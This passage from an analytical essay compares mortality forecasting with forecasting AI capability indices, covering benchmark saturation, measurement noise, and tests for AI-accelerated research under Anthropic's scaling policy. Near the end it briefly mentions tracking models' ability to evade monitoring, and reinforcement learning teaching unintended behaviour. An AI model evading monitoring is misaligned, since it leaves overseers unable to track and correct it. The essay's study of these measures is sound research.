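By mid-November OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). According to Hong, it and Claude Fable 5.2 now lead the index. A score of 174 would be just inside Epoch AI's interval and about five points, or four months of progress, above the drift forecast. A much higher score would suggest that the pace had increased again or that new benchmarks had changed the scale.

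### Compared with mortality forecasts

Most of the large errors in both fields have been underestimates of progress. Demographers underestimated life expectancy, and AI forecasters who relied on data from before reasoning models underestimated capability. The forecasters had extended an older, slower trend, but progress sped up in the areas that mattered most.

The errors arose in different parts of the model. In mortality, much of the error came from holding the loadings fixed, so a forecaster could predict the index perfectly and still get life expectancy wrong. In the ECI example, the forecast of the index was off by 26.6 points before anyone used it to predict a benchmark.

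The AI errors also built up much faster. In the tests by Booth and colleagues, forecasts of men's life expectancy for the 15 years to 2000 were too low by an average of 0.6 to 1.0 years, depending on the method, which is a few years' worth of improvement. The ECI forecast from June 2024 fell behind by 1.8 years' worth of progress in under two years. More than 11 points of the error had already appeared after six months, when OpenAI released o1.

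Mortality forecasts usually drift from the actual values gradually, so a forecaster who checks them after five years may see nothing unusual. The AI forecast failed early and obviously, so its maker could have replaced it within a year. The forecasts made from the short record in 2025 show that the estimates could settle quickly but could overshoot first.

Demographers have tested forecasts up to 50 years ahead. Because the published ECI starts in 2023, a backtest that uses even one year of it to estimate the drift can only test forecasts less than three years ahead.

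## Why benchmarks and capability jumps do not behave like age curves

Lee–Carter forecasts benefit from the regularity of death rates. Rates change gradually from one age to the next, the same ages appear in the table every year, and each rate averages over thousands or millions of people. Benchmark scores lack this regularity, so capability forecasts can fail in ways demographers rarely have to consider.

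### Benchmarks have no natural order

People aged 62 die at nearly the same rate as people aged 61 or 63. If a small country has no deaths at 62 in some year, a demographer can estimate the rate from the ages on either side. If the model gives age 62 a much larger loading than its neighbors, the mistake is visible on a chart. Hyndman and Ullah's smoothing relies on this similarity between adjacent ages, as does Girosi and King's measure of how jagged an age profile is.

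Benchmarks can go in any order, and sorting them by difficulty doesn't make neighbors alike. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on the ECI scale, but ARC-AGI's slope is more than twice as steep. A forecaster therefore can't detect an error in one benchmark's slope by comparing it with the slopes of nearby benchmarks, and the resulting forecast error grows every year. If WeirdML's true slope is 0.08, the estimate is 0.10, and the frontier rises by 14 points a year, the forecast logit gains an extra 0.28 a year. After three years, a forecast that should have been 50% is 70%.

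Successive versions of one test are the closest equivalent to neighboring ages. Each version of the ARC-AGI puzzles expands on the one before, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, so later versions should be harder. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Claude Opus 5's scores fall with each version, from 97.5% to 90.4% to 30.2%, but GPT-6 Astra got 98.5%, 95.0% and 99.9%. ARC Prize also ran Astra on the third version with plainer software around the model, and it scored 62.7%, so whether scores follow the expected order depends on how the evaluator runs the test.

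### Benchmarks wear out

A benchmark stops measuring progress when scores get close to 100%, but death rates at a given age can keep improving on the log scale. Age 62 will still be in the mortality table in 2100, and although death rates at some ages are already very low, each further halving is an equal step on that scale.

Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of mathematics problems with known answers, in July 2025. By September 2026 AI models had solved every problem at least once and Epoch AI had declared the test saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). A much harder test was already available. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and asked models to prove or disprove them in the proof-checking language Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra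 scored 3% and four other models scored zero.

These two tests are hard to compare because Astra scores near the ceiling of one and the floor of the other. Its 3% on the harder test represents two solved problems, and a third would raise the logit by 0.42. Other benchmarks have to link the two tests, so the index's future values depend partly on which tests Epoch AI adds.

METR's time horizons have a similar problem. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 5 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. But METR's tests contained few tasks that long, and the 95% interval ran from 5.3 hours, almost no improvement over Opus 4.5, to 66 hours.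 The top of the interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or roughly two years of progress at the long-run pace Cotra gives.

By November, METR's evaluators were reporting the same difficulty more generally. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

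A demographer who changes methods can recalculate death rates for 1900 from the same archives, but AI evaluators can't always retest old models. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks, it re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of 33 models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools, and some had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend.

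### The frontier is a maximum of a few estimates

A death rate calculated from 10,000 deaths has a random error of about 1%. The capability frontier, however, depends on the single model with the highest estimate, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

Suppose three companies release equally capable models, and each ECI estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, which matches the six-point intervals for recent leading models. On average, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 points too high, which is more than a month of progress. With ten models, this bias is 2.8 points. A constant bias would not affect the estimated drift, but if more developers compete at the frontier each year, the bias grows and makes the trend look steeper than it is.

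A record also can't fall, except when Epoch AI revises old values. The interval around the June 2024 drift forecast ran from about 114 to 158, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already reached 130, so values below 130 were impossible without such a revision.

Record life expectancy, the highest figure for any country in each year, is comparable to the frontier of AI benchmark scores. In 2002, Oeppen and Vaupel found that the record for women had risen by almost three months a year since 1840. But each national figure averages over a whole population and comes out every year, while the timing of advances at the AI frontier depends on when a few companies choose to release models.

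### The record is too short to count rare events

Sweden's mortality record begins in 1751 and the published ECI in 2023. A short record widens the forecast interval and makes it almost impossible to estimate how often unusual events occur. *The impact of mortality shocks on modelling and insurance valuation* (Schnürch, Kleinow and colleagues, 2022) compares 2020 with every year back to 1900 for several European countries. In all nine countries studied, 2020 was among the ten worst years for changes in mortality, and most of the others were years of war or earlier pandemics.

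The ECI covers three and a half years and includes one major change in training method, the arrival of reasoning models. At the 95% level, this is compatible with an average rate anywhere from one such change in 140 years to three every two years, so a forecaster can't calculate a useful probability of another from the index alone.

### Developers train for the tests, and evaluators run them differently

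A developer can raise a model's benchmark score without improving its other work equally. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, optimize for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers. By contrast, even if a health ministry targets infant mortality because international rankings include it, the rate falls only if more infants survive.

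Old questions can also end up in the training data. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on it, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. Because the models might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built another version from flaws discovered between June and August 2026. Astra still led on that version, but with 39.0% to Sol's 5.5%. The new flaws may also have been harder to exploit, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. Still, a forecaster who had only the original test would have thought Astra had fully mastered the skill.

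If developers stop training hard for a group of benchmarks, forecasts based on those benchmarks' old slopes will be too high. The ECI may also be a poor measure of a model's usefulness. Hong found that neither of the models leading it in November met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees on tasks from its own work.

The test set-up can matter as much as the model. ARC Prize ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses, the software that passes information between a model and a test. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

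| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At low effort, changing the harness raised the same model's score by 80 points. The standard harness puts developers on equal terms, while the other comes closer to showing what a customer could get from the model. Either can support a forecast, but switching between them partway through a series will create a false jump.

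Two versions of AutomationBench, a business workflow test, show different gains for the same new model. OpenAI reported a rise from 18.1% for Sol to 41.4% for Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own implementation, reported 60% and 69%. The gain in logits is 1.16 in OpenAI's figures and 0.40 in Artificial Analysis's, so a forecaster's estimate of the benchmark's slope could differ almost threefold depending on which pair of scores was used.

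### A steep rise on one benchmark

People use the word "jump" for several events. A score can rise sharply on one benchmark while the capability index rises steadily. The index can rise suddenly to a higher level and then continue at its old pace. Its slope can also change, which moves it further from the old trend every year.

A steady index can easily produce a steep rise on one test. Suppose capability rises by Ho and colleagues' estimate of 0.55 units a year, and a benchmark has a slope of 5, a value chosen for illustration. The logit of the score then rises by 2.75 a year. Going from 5% to 95% requires a change of

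2 × ln(0.95/0.05) = 5.89

which takes 5.89/2.75, or about 2.1 years.

| Years after reaching 5% | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −2.94 | −1.57 | −0.19 | 1.18 | 2.56 |
| Score | 5% | 17% | 45% | 77% | 93% |

The score rises by 12 points in the first half-year and by 59 points over the following year, even though capability rises at a constant rate. With a slope of 10, the full rise would take about 13 months. With a slope of 1, like WinoGrande's, it would take almost 11 years.

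On FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, the best score at launch was about 5%, according to 量子位, and Astra reached 97.6% fourteen months later. The figures below come from the two versions of the test.

| Date | Model | Version | Score | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | Old | 5% | −2.9 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Old | 19% | −1.5 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | New | 87.8% | 2.0 |
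| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | New | 97.6% | 3.7 |

The score rose by 14 points, then 69, then 10. The logit rose much more evenly, at about 4, 6 and 7 units a year. Most of the apparent leap in the middle therefore comes from the shape of the logistic curve.

The score still climbed faster than expected from the general index. Its logit rose by 6.6 while the frontier rose by about 19 ECI points, from 147 for o3 to 166 for Astra. If the index explained the whole climb, the benchmark's slope would be 0.35 logits per ECI point, compared with 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A test whose problems are all about equally hard could have a slope that steep. Astra is also better at mathematics than expected from its general index.

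Changes to the test also explain part of the rise. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (the units of text they process) because they kept running out, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In June 2026, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7 more. If no model could get credit for those 19 problems before, the highest possible score was about 62%, and Gemini 3 Pro's 19% would be about 31% of that maximum. Technical failures also lowered some early scores. Grok 4 scored 2% in July 2025, when 8 of its 48 problems ran into connection errors.

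With so few problems, one answer can change the logit substantially when a score is near the ceiling. Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. One more mistake would have lowered its logit from 3.7 to 3.0, a drop as large as the frontier's normal gain on this test in about six weeks.

Other measurements of the same two OpenAI models differ widely. The ECI values in this table come from Lee and the rest from OpenAI.

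| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 162 | 166 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 |

Astra's four-point gain on ECI equals only three to four months of progress at the recent pace, and the other composite index hardly changed, although ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change". That index can stay nearly flat even when results on individual tests change a lot. For example, Artificial Analysis found that Astra's hallucination rate on one of its tests fell from 92% to 51%.

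### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers had a similar argument earlier, about model size rather than release dates. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. On some arithmetic problems, for example, accuracy stayed near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rose sharply. They argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

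*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that scoring rules created most of the suddenness of capability jumps. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets a ten-token answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one token right | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
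|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all ten right | 0.1% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

When a benchmark counts an answer as correct only if every token is right, a model's accuracy on single tokens can rise from 50% to 80% with little visible effect on its score, and a further rise to 95% can add almost 50 points. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the sudden abilities reported in one large collection of tasks involved two scoring rules, both of which gave no partial credit. When they rescored arithmetic answers by how many characters were wrong, improvement looked gradual. Larger test sets also showed that small models had already been getting a few answers right.

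Wei replied that people who ask for a sum need the correct answer, so accuracy on the whole answer is often the quantity worth forecasting. The 2022 paper had already reported that, on some tasks, a smoother measure improved before accuracy did. The smoother measure helps a forecaster only if someone can work out in advance how it translates into accuracy.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. On several tests, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level and then began to improve, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. The choice of scoring rule therefore explains many sudden abilities but probably not all of them.

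The logistic curve in the ECI can fit a sharp rise from either cause once some models score in the middle of the range. Before then, the scores contain little information for fitting the curve. Four of the five models on FrontierMath Erdős scored zero, and their results don't show whether any came close to a proof.

### Steps and changes of slope

A jump in the index itself is more serious because it affects the forecasts for every benchmark. When reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the index jumped by 4.7 points and began to rise faster.

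The drift rule can't distinguish a one-time step from a change of slope. If the index has just risen by an extra 4.7 points at the end of a 1.5-year record, the rule raises the forecast for two years ahead by 4.7 × (1 + 2/1.5), or 11.0 points. That is too much if the rise was a one-time step, but it may be too little if the slope has increased.

| What the extra 4.7 points turn out to be | Correct change to the forecast | Change under the drift rule |
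|---|---|---|
| A temporary shock that disappears | 0 | +11.0 |
| A lasting step, with the old slope afterward | +4.7 | +11.0 |
| A lasting step, with a slope 8 points a year steeper | +20.7 | +11.0 |

The arrival of reasoning models resembled the last row. A drift forecast made at o1-mini's release, using the record since GPT-4, would have risen by 6.9 points a year and reached 148.7 in June 2026, but the actual figure was 162.5. On the day o1-mini came out, though, all three rows would have looked identical, and forecasters could have distinguished them only by using later releases.

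The size of a jump also depends on the scale used to measure it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 of METR's tasks without assuming that each doubling of human completion time adds the same difficulty for AI. Difficulty for AI hardly increased with human time between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost linearly with the logarithm of time outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model series that improved steadily would appear to jump as its time horizon passed through the 2-to-30-minute range.

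*General capability* concludes that claims about big leaps and small increments have no firm basis because there is no uniform scale. This objection is strongest against claims of gradual acceleration, because a suitable change of scale can turn any smoothly rising curve into a straight line. Rescaling can't close a gap between two consecutive models, but it can make that gap look larger or smaller than the others.

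### A pandemic year in the Lee–Carter model

Sudden changes in mortality are usually increases and often temporary. The Lee–Carter model still treats them as lasting, and a shock in the last year of data also changes the estimated drift.

Schnürch and colleagues worked out the effect for a pandemic that raises death rates at all ages by the same proportion, c, which is roughly what COVID-19 did among adults in several countries. Each log death rate rises by log(1 + c), so with A age groups the log rates rise by A·log(1 + c) in total. The loadings sum to 1, so the index has to rise by that same total. If the record has n yearly steps, the forecast log death rate at age x, h years ahead, rises by

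b(x) × A·log(1 + c) × (1 + h/n)

Their example has 12 age groups, 30 years of data and a 10% pandemic shock in the final year, which raises the index by 1.14. If mortality then returns to normal, the forecast death rate for the group aged 60 to 64, which has a loading of 0.075, is 9.3% too high after one year and 15.6% too high after 20. The model also spreads the shock across age groups according to their long-run loadings. After 20 years, the forecast is 21% too high for a group with a loading of 0.10 and 10% too high for one with a loading of 0.05, although the pandemic hit both equally.

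They then fitted the model to 1991–2020 data from Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland, once with the actual 2020 death rates and once with the rates the model would have forecast a year earlier. The average rates and loadings barely differed between the two fits, but in most populations the 2020 index was clearly higher with the actual rates.

The difference was large enough to matter to insurers. For Polish men aged 65, the value of a 30-year annuity, which pays a fixed sum each year while the holder lives, fell by 9%. For Italian men aged 35, the value of a 30-year life insurance policy rose by 29%. An insurer that relied on these values would have set aside too little for pensions if mortality recovered.

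In a second test, the researchers assumed that death rates returned to their expected level in 2021 and started the forecast from that year. The central forecasts then usually differed by 5% or less, since 2020 was no longer an endpoint. But the rise and the recovery both counted as shocks, so the estimated variance was up to 6.7 times higher. For Spanish women, this made the intervals for annuity values 2.6 times as wide. Adding later years wouldn't narrow the intervals much as long as 2020 stays in the data.

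### How far mortality shocks reverse

A forecaster who knows that a shock is temporary can leave it out of the trend, but past shocks are a mixed guide to how long a new one will last. US life expectancy fell by almost 12 years in the 1918 influenza pandemic but was above its 1917 level by 1919.

The recovery from COVID-19 took longer. In 2020, age-adjusted death rates among Polish men and Spanish women rose back to their 2008 levels. In the United States, life expectancy fell from 78.8 years in 2019 to 76.4 in 2021, then recovered to 78.4 in 2023. By then it had made up most of the loss, but not the improvement that would normally have occurred over those four years.

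Russia's crisis in the 1990s lasted much longer. Life expectancy for men fell from about 65 years in 1987 to between 57 and 58 in 1994, recovered briefly, fell again, and returned to its 1987 level only in the early 2010s. *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space* (Clark, 2026) charts the yearly changes by age, showing that working-age men bore much of the crisis and that the recovery was partial. A forecaster in 1994 who expected a quick return to normal would have been wrong for nearly two decades. One who extended the fall since 1987 for another 25 years would have predicted about 31 years for 2019, when the actual figure was 68.

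## Using an index to detect faster AI progress

A change in the slope of a capability index makes a forecast inaccurate, but laboratories and evaluators also look for such changes. If AI systems do more of the work of designing and training their successors, new models may improve faster and the index should rise more steeply. Ho and colleagues designed a test for acceleration with this possibility in mind. In Lee–Carter terms, it is a test for a change in the drift.

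Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold that depends partly on whether AI progress has sped up. Cotra (2026) summarizes the threshold's two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The automation of AI research must also be a plausible cause. The slope of an index can help to settle only the first condition.

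### A test on simulated data

Nobody knows the exact date or size of a real acceleration, so Ho and colleagues simulated data in which capability rose at a steady rate until a known date and then twice as fast. They added noise and, as with the real scores, fitted a line with one bend and estimated the date of the bend. They then divided the later slope by the earlier one. If this slope ratio passed a set threshold, they counted this as an acceleration.

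With moderate noise, the test detected a doubling within two to three months. Its false-alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%.

A simplified example shows why it is hard to detect a speedup quickly with few false alarms. Suppose the frontier has been rising by 14 ECI points a year and the pace doubles. Three months later, the frontier is only 3.5 points above the old trend. Suppose also that each model's estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. A forecaster who knows the old trend exactly raises the alarm when a new model's estimate is too far above it.

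| Points above trend needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm from a model released 3 months after the doubling | The same at 6 months | Chance of a false alarm in ten models if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | Over 99% | 76% |
| 3 | 61% | 99% | 39% |
| 4 | 39% | 95% | 12% |

Raising the threshold prevents false alarms but delays detection. Waiting makes faster progress easier to detect because the gap keeps growing while the typical error stays the same, but the test is meant to give early warning. A real forecaster also has to estimate the old trend and the date of the break, which makes the task harder.

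An alarm is more trustworthy when real accelerations are more common. Suppose the pace doubles in 20 of 100 periods, and a test detects 18 of those doublings. If the test also raises a false alarm in 38% of the other 80 periods, it produces about 30 false alarms, and only 37% of its alarms are right. With a false-alarm rate of 14%, 62% of its alarms would be right. Such an alarm is a good reason to look for other evidence, but weak grounds for a decision by itself.

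### Anthropic's index

Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, uses Epoch AI's method and adds the company's own benchmarks. Online notes titled *Epoch AI* describe the inputs as about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few scores connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI values are not directly comparable with ECI values. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports that Anthropic has published the results as a chart without a table, and it uses values read off the image.

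*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model gave a slope ratio of about 1.7, and that newer unreleased models raised the estimate to about 1.9. Mowshowitz says that with public models alone, one could argue for a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in pace.

Both figures are close to the policy's threshold of two, so small choices matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the speedup from AI below twofold in its public risk report in August. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk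 from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

### METR's assessment

METR's evaluators worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

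| Estimate | Ratio of new pace to old |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, range across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR suggested that the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers'. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's warnings that overfitting to benchmarks could have inflated the estimate and that progress on the AECI may not extend to less well-defined work.

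The overall judgment also drew on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't check how strongly it supports a figure of two. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it.

### How much the ratio depends on the break

As a rough check, the table below splits each record at one model and gives the average yearly rise before and after it, using Epoch AI's public index values from September 1, 2026. The earlier periods start with o1-mini in September 2024, except Anthropic's, which starts with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024.

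| Models | Break | Last model | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Fable 5 | 14.8 | 14.9 | 1.0 |
| All developers | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | Claude Fable 5 | 12.8 | 18.2 | 1.4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 14.8 | 16.5 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 12.8 | 21.1 | 1.6 |
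| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 12.9 | 16.4 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Fable 5 | 12.9 | 22.4 | 1.7 |

Moving the break by two months changes the result for all developers from no acceleration to a ratio of 1.4. Adding Fable 5, which came out twelve days after Opus 4.8, raises Anthropic's ratio from 1.3 to 1.7. A regression would be steadier than these endpoint calculations, but it would still include few models from after the break.

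A one-time step in the index also raises the ratio. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year, with one additional lasting step of 5 points halfway through the final year. If the old line is well established and a second line has to join it at the start of that year, the second line's best-fitting slope is about 20.6. The slope ratio is then about 1.4, although the pace is the same before and after the step.

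This matters for the AECI because Mythos Preview scored well above earlier Claude models. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post, refits METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope. This version fit the data quite well with a slope ratio of 1.63, or 1.69 when the new slope started ten weeks later. METR had argued against a jump alone, and in these fits the slope also rose, but by a factor of less than 1.9. The chart has too few points to determine how much of the rise was a jump.

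OpenAI included its own version of the index in the GPT-6.2 system card in November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues published METR's version, the MCI, in a capability update on November 20. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tested longer and more open-ended work for that update. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. An index based mainly on tasks that a computer can check could therefore accelerate while the judgment needed to direct research improves more slowly.

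### Pretraining loss as an alternative

An index depends on its benchmarks, so OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed tracking pretraining loss as well. To calculate it, an evaluator gives the model text it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each correct token. The negative logarithm of that probability measures how unexpected the token was, and the average over all tokens is the loss, also called log-perplexity. A loss of 0.90 corresponds to a typical probability of 41% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.70 to 50%.

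*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most advances in AI build on better prediction of large amounts of text, so developers should compare their models by how well they predict it. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a prediction of further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki proposes common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

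OpenAI published the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two joined lines to these losses and put the break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 to 0.70 would take eight years at the old rate and a little over one year at the new rate.

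That ratio of 7.1 doesn't mean that AI as a whole is advancing seven times as fast. The early slope was close to zero, so a small error in it changes the ratio greatly. With an early slope of 0.03, for example, the ratio would be 5.2. Progress can also continue while loss stays flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Over the same period, the ECI rose from 126 to 153.

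Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three problems with using it as a limit. One is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. The table gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI models, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

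| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had different AECI scores (130, 133 and 140) despite having nearly the same loss.

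Kaplan's other two objections concern how companies would respond to a limit, as 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) explains. A developer could avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing, by changing its training to make the measured loss worse without making the model worse. A limit on pretraining could also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, where Kaplan sees a greater risk that models will learn unintended behavior. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

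Losses from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company measured its models on its own code and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 1,000 on a passage. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to a common limit.

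A change in how a company divides text could bend the curve even when all the models are its own. Mowshowitz reports this concern about OpenAI's older models, and also the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the chart's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artifact, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data.

The two measures are more informative together, because loss can reveal faster progress in pretraining even if benchmarks are saturated, while an index includes the effects of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's charts include an unreleased model from November that had a much lower loss than earlier models and a much higher index score than Claude Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan wants developers to track loss alongside the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring,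 and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### What a slope shows about cause

A slope ratio measures a change in output. More computing power, more staff, a new training method, or help from AI could each produce the same ratio, so identifying the cause requires other evidence.

The public frontier had already sped up by almost the same factor in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. After METR's report, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that OpenAI accounted for that earlier change. AI coding agents were then too weak to explain it. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning may simply have given them the same boost a year later, so that each company doubled its pace once.

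Anthropic's public scores fit this account, since they began rising faster late in 2025. OpenAI's are less clear, because they show almost no second acceleration if the break is placed at GPT-5 but a large one if it is placed at GPT-5 Pro, two months later. Even a clear pattern in the scores would not show how much AI had helped either company develop and apply the new methods.

METR used other evidence to judge the cause. It ruled out faster growth in training compute, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the gains in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but had no decisive evidence for this, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's role. METR also found that AI systems had not yet done major, high-impact training work independently.

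If AI did cause the whole change, it must have sped up researchers by more than the slope ratio. Cotra starts from the fact that capability depends on both training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. For progress to double from two units to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three. Cotra also assumes that researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor. Tripling algorithmic progress then takes nine times as much labor.

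With these assumptions, a slope ratio of r implies that researchers' effective labor has grown by a factor of (2r − 1)². METR's range of estimates for the AECI gives very different answers:

| Slope ratio | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied increase in research labor | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 7.8 times | 23 times |

Cotra thinks the present figure may be about ten, because researchers use up the easier improvements sooner and need more help to keep the same pace. Anthropic's staff gave estimates as high as twelve in informal polls, but METR put little weight on them because respondents had thought about the question only briefly.

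If diminishing returns make each improvement harder to find than the last, growing help from AI could be what keeps the index on a straight line. A steady slope is therefore not evidence that AI contributes nothing. To tell whether AI is contributing, outsiders need figures on the inputs to research. Anthropic has begun to publish measures of the share of its research and development that AI performs and of how it allocates its computing power.

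## Which corrections from mortality forecasting transfer to AI

Demographers have six main ways to improve on a plain Lee–Carter forecast. They start from observed death rates, weight recent data more, let loadings change, forecast related populations together, make the speed of progress depend on the level already reached, and set intervals from past errors. AI forecasters have tried only some of the equivalents. The index values Epoch AI published on September 1, 2026 allow small tests of four of the six. Forecasters did not have those values at the earlier dates used in the tests, so the tests somewhat overstate how well every method would have performed.

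### Starting from the latest scores

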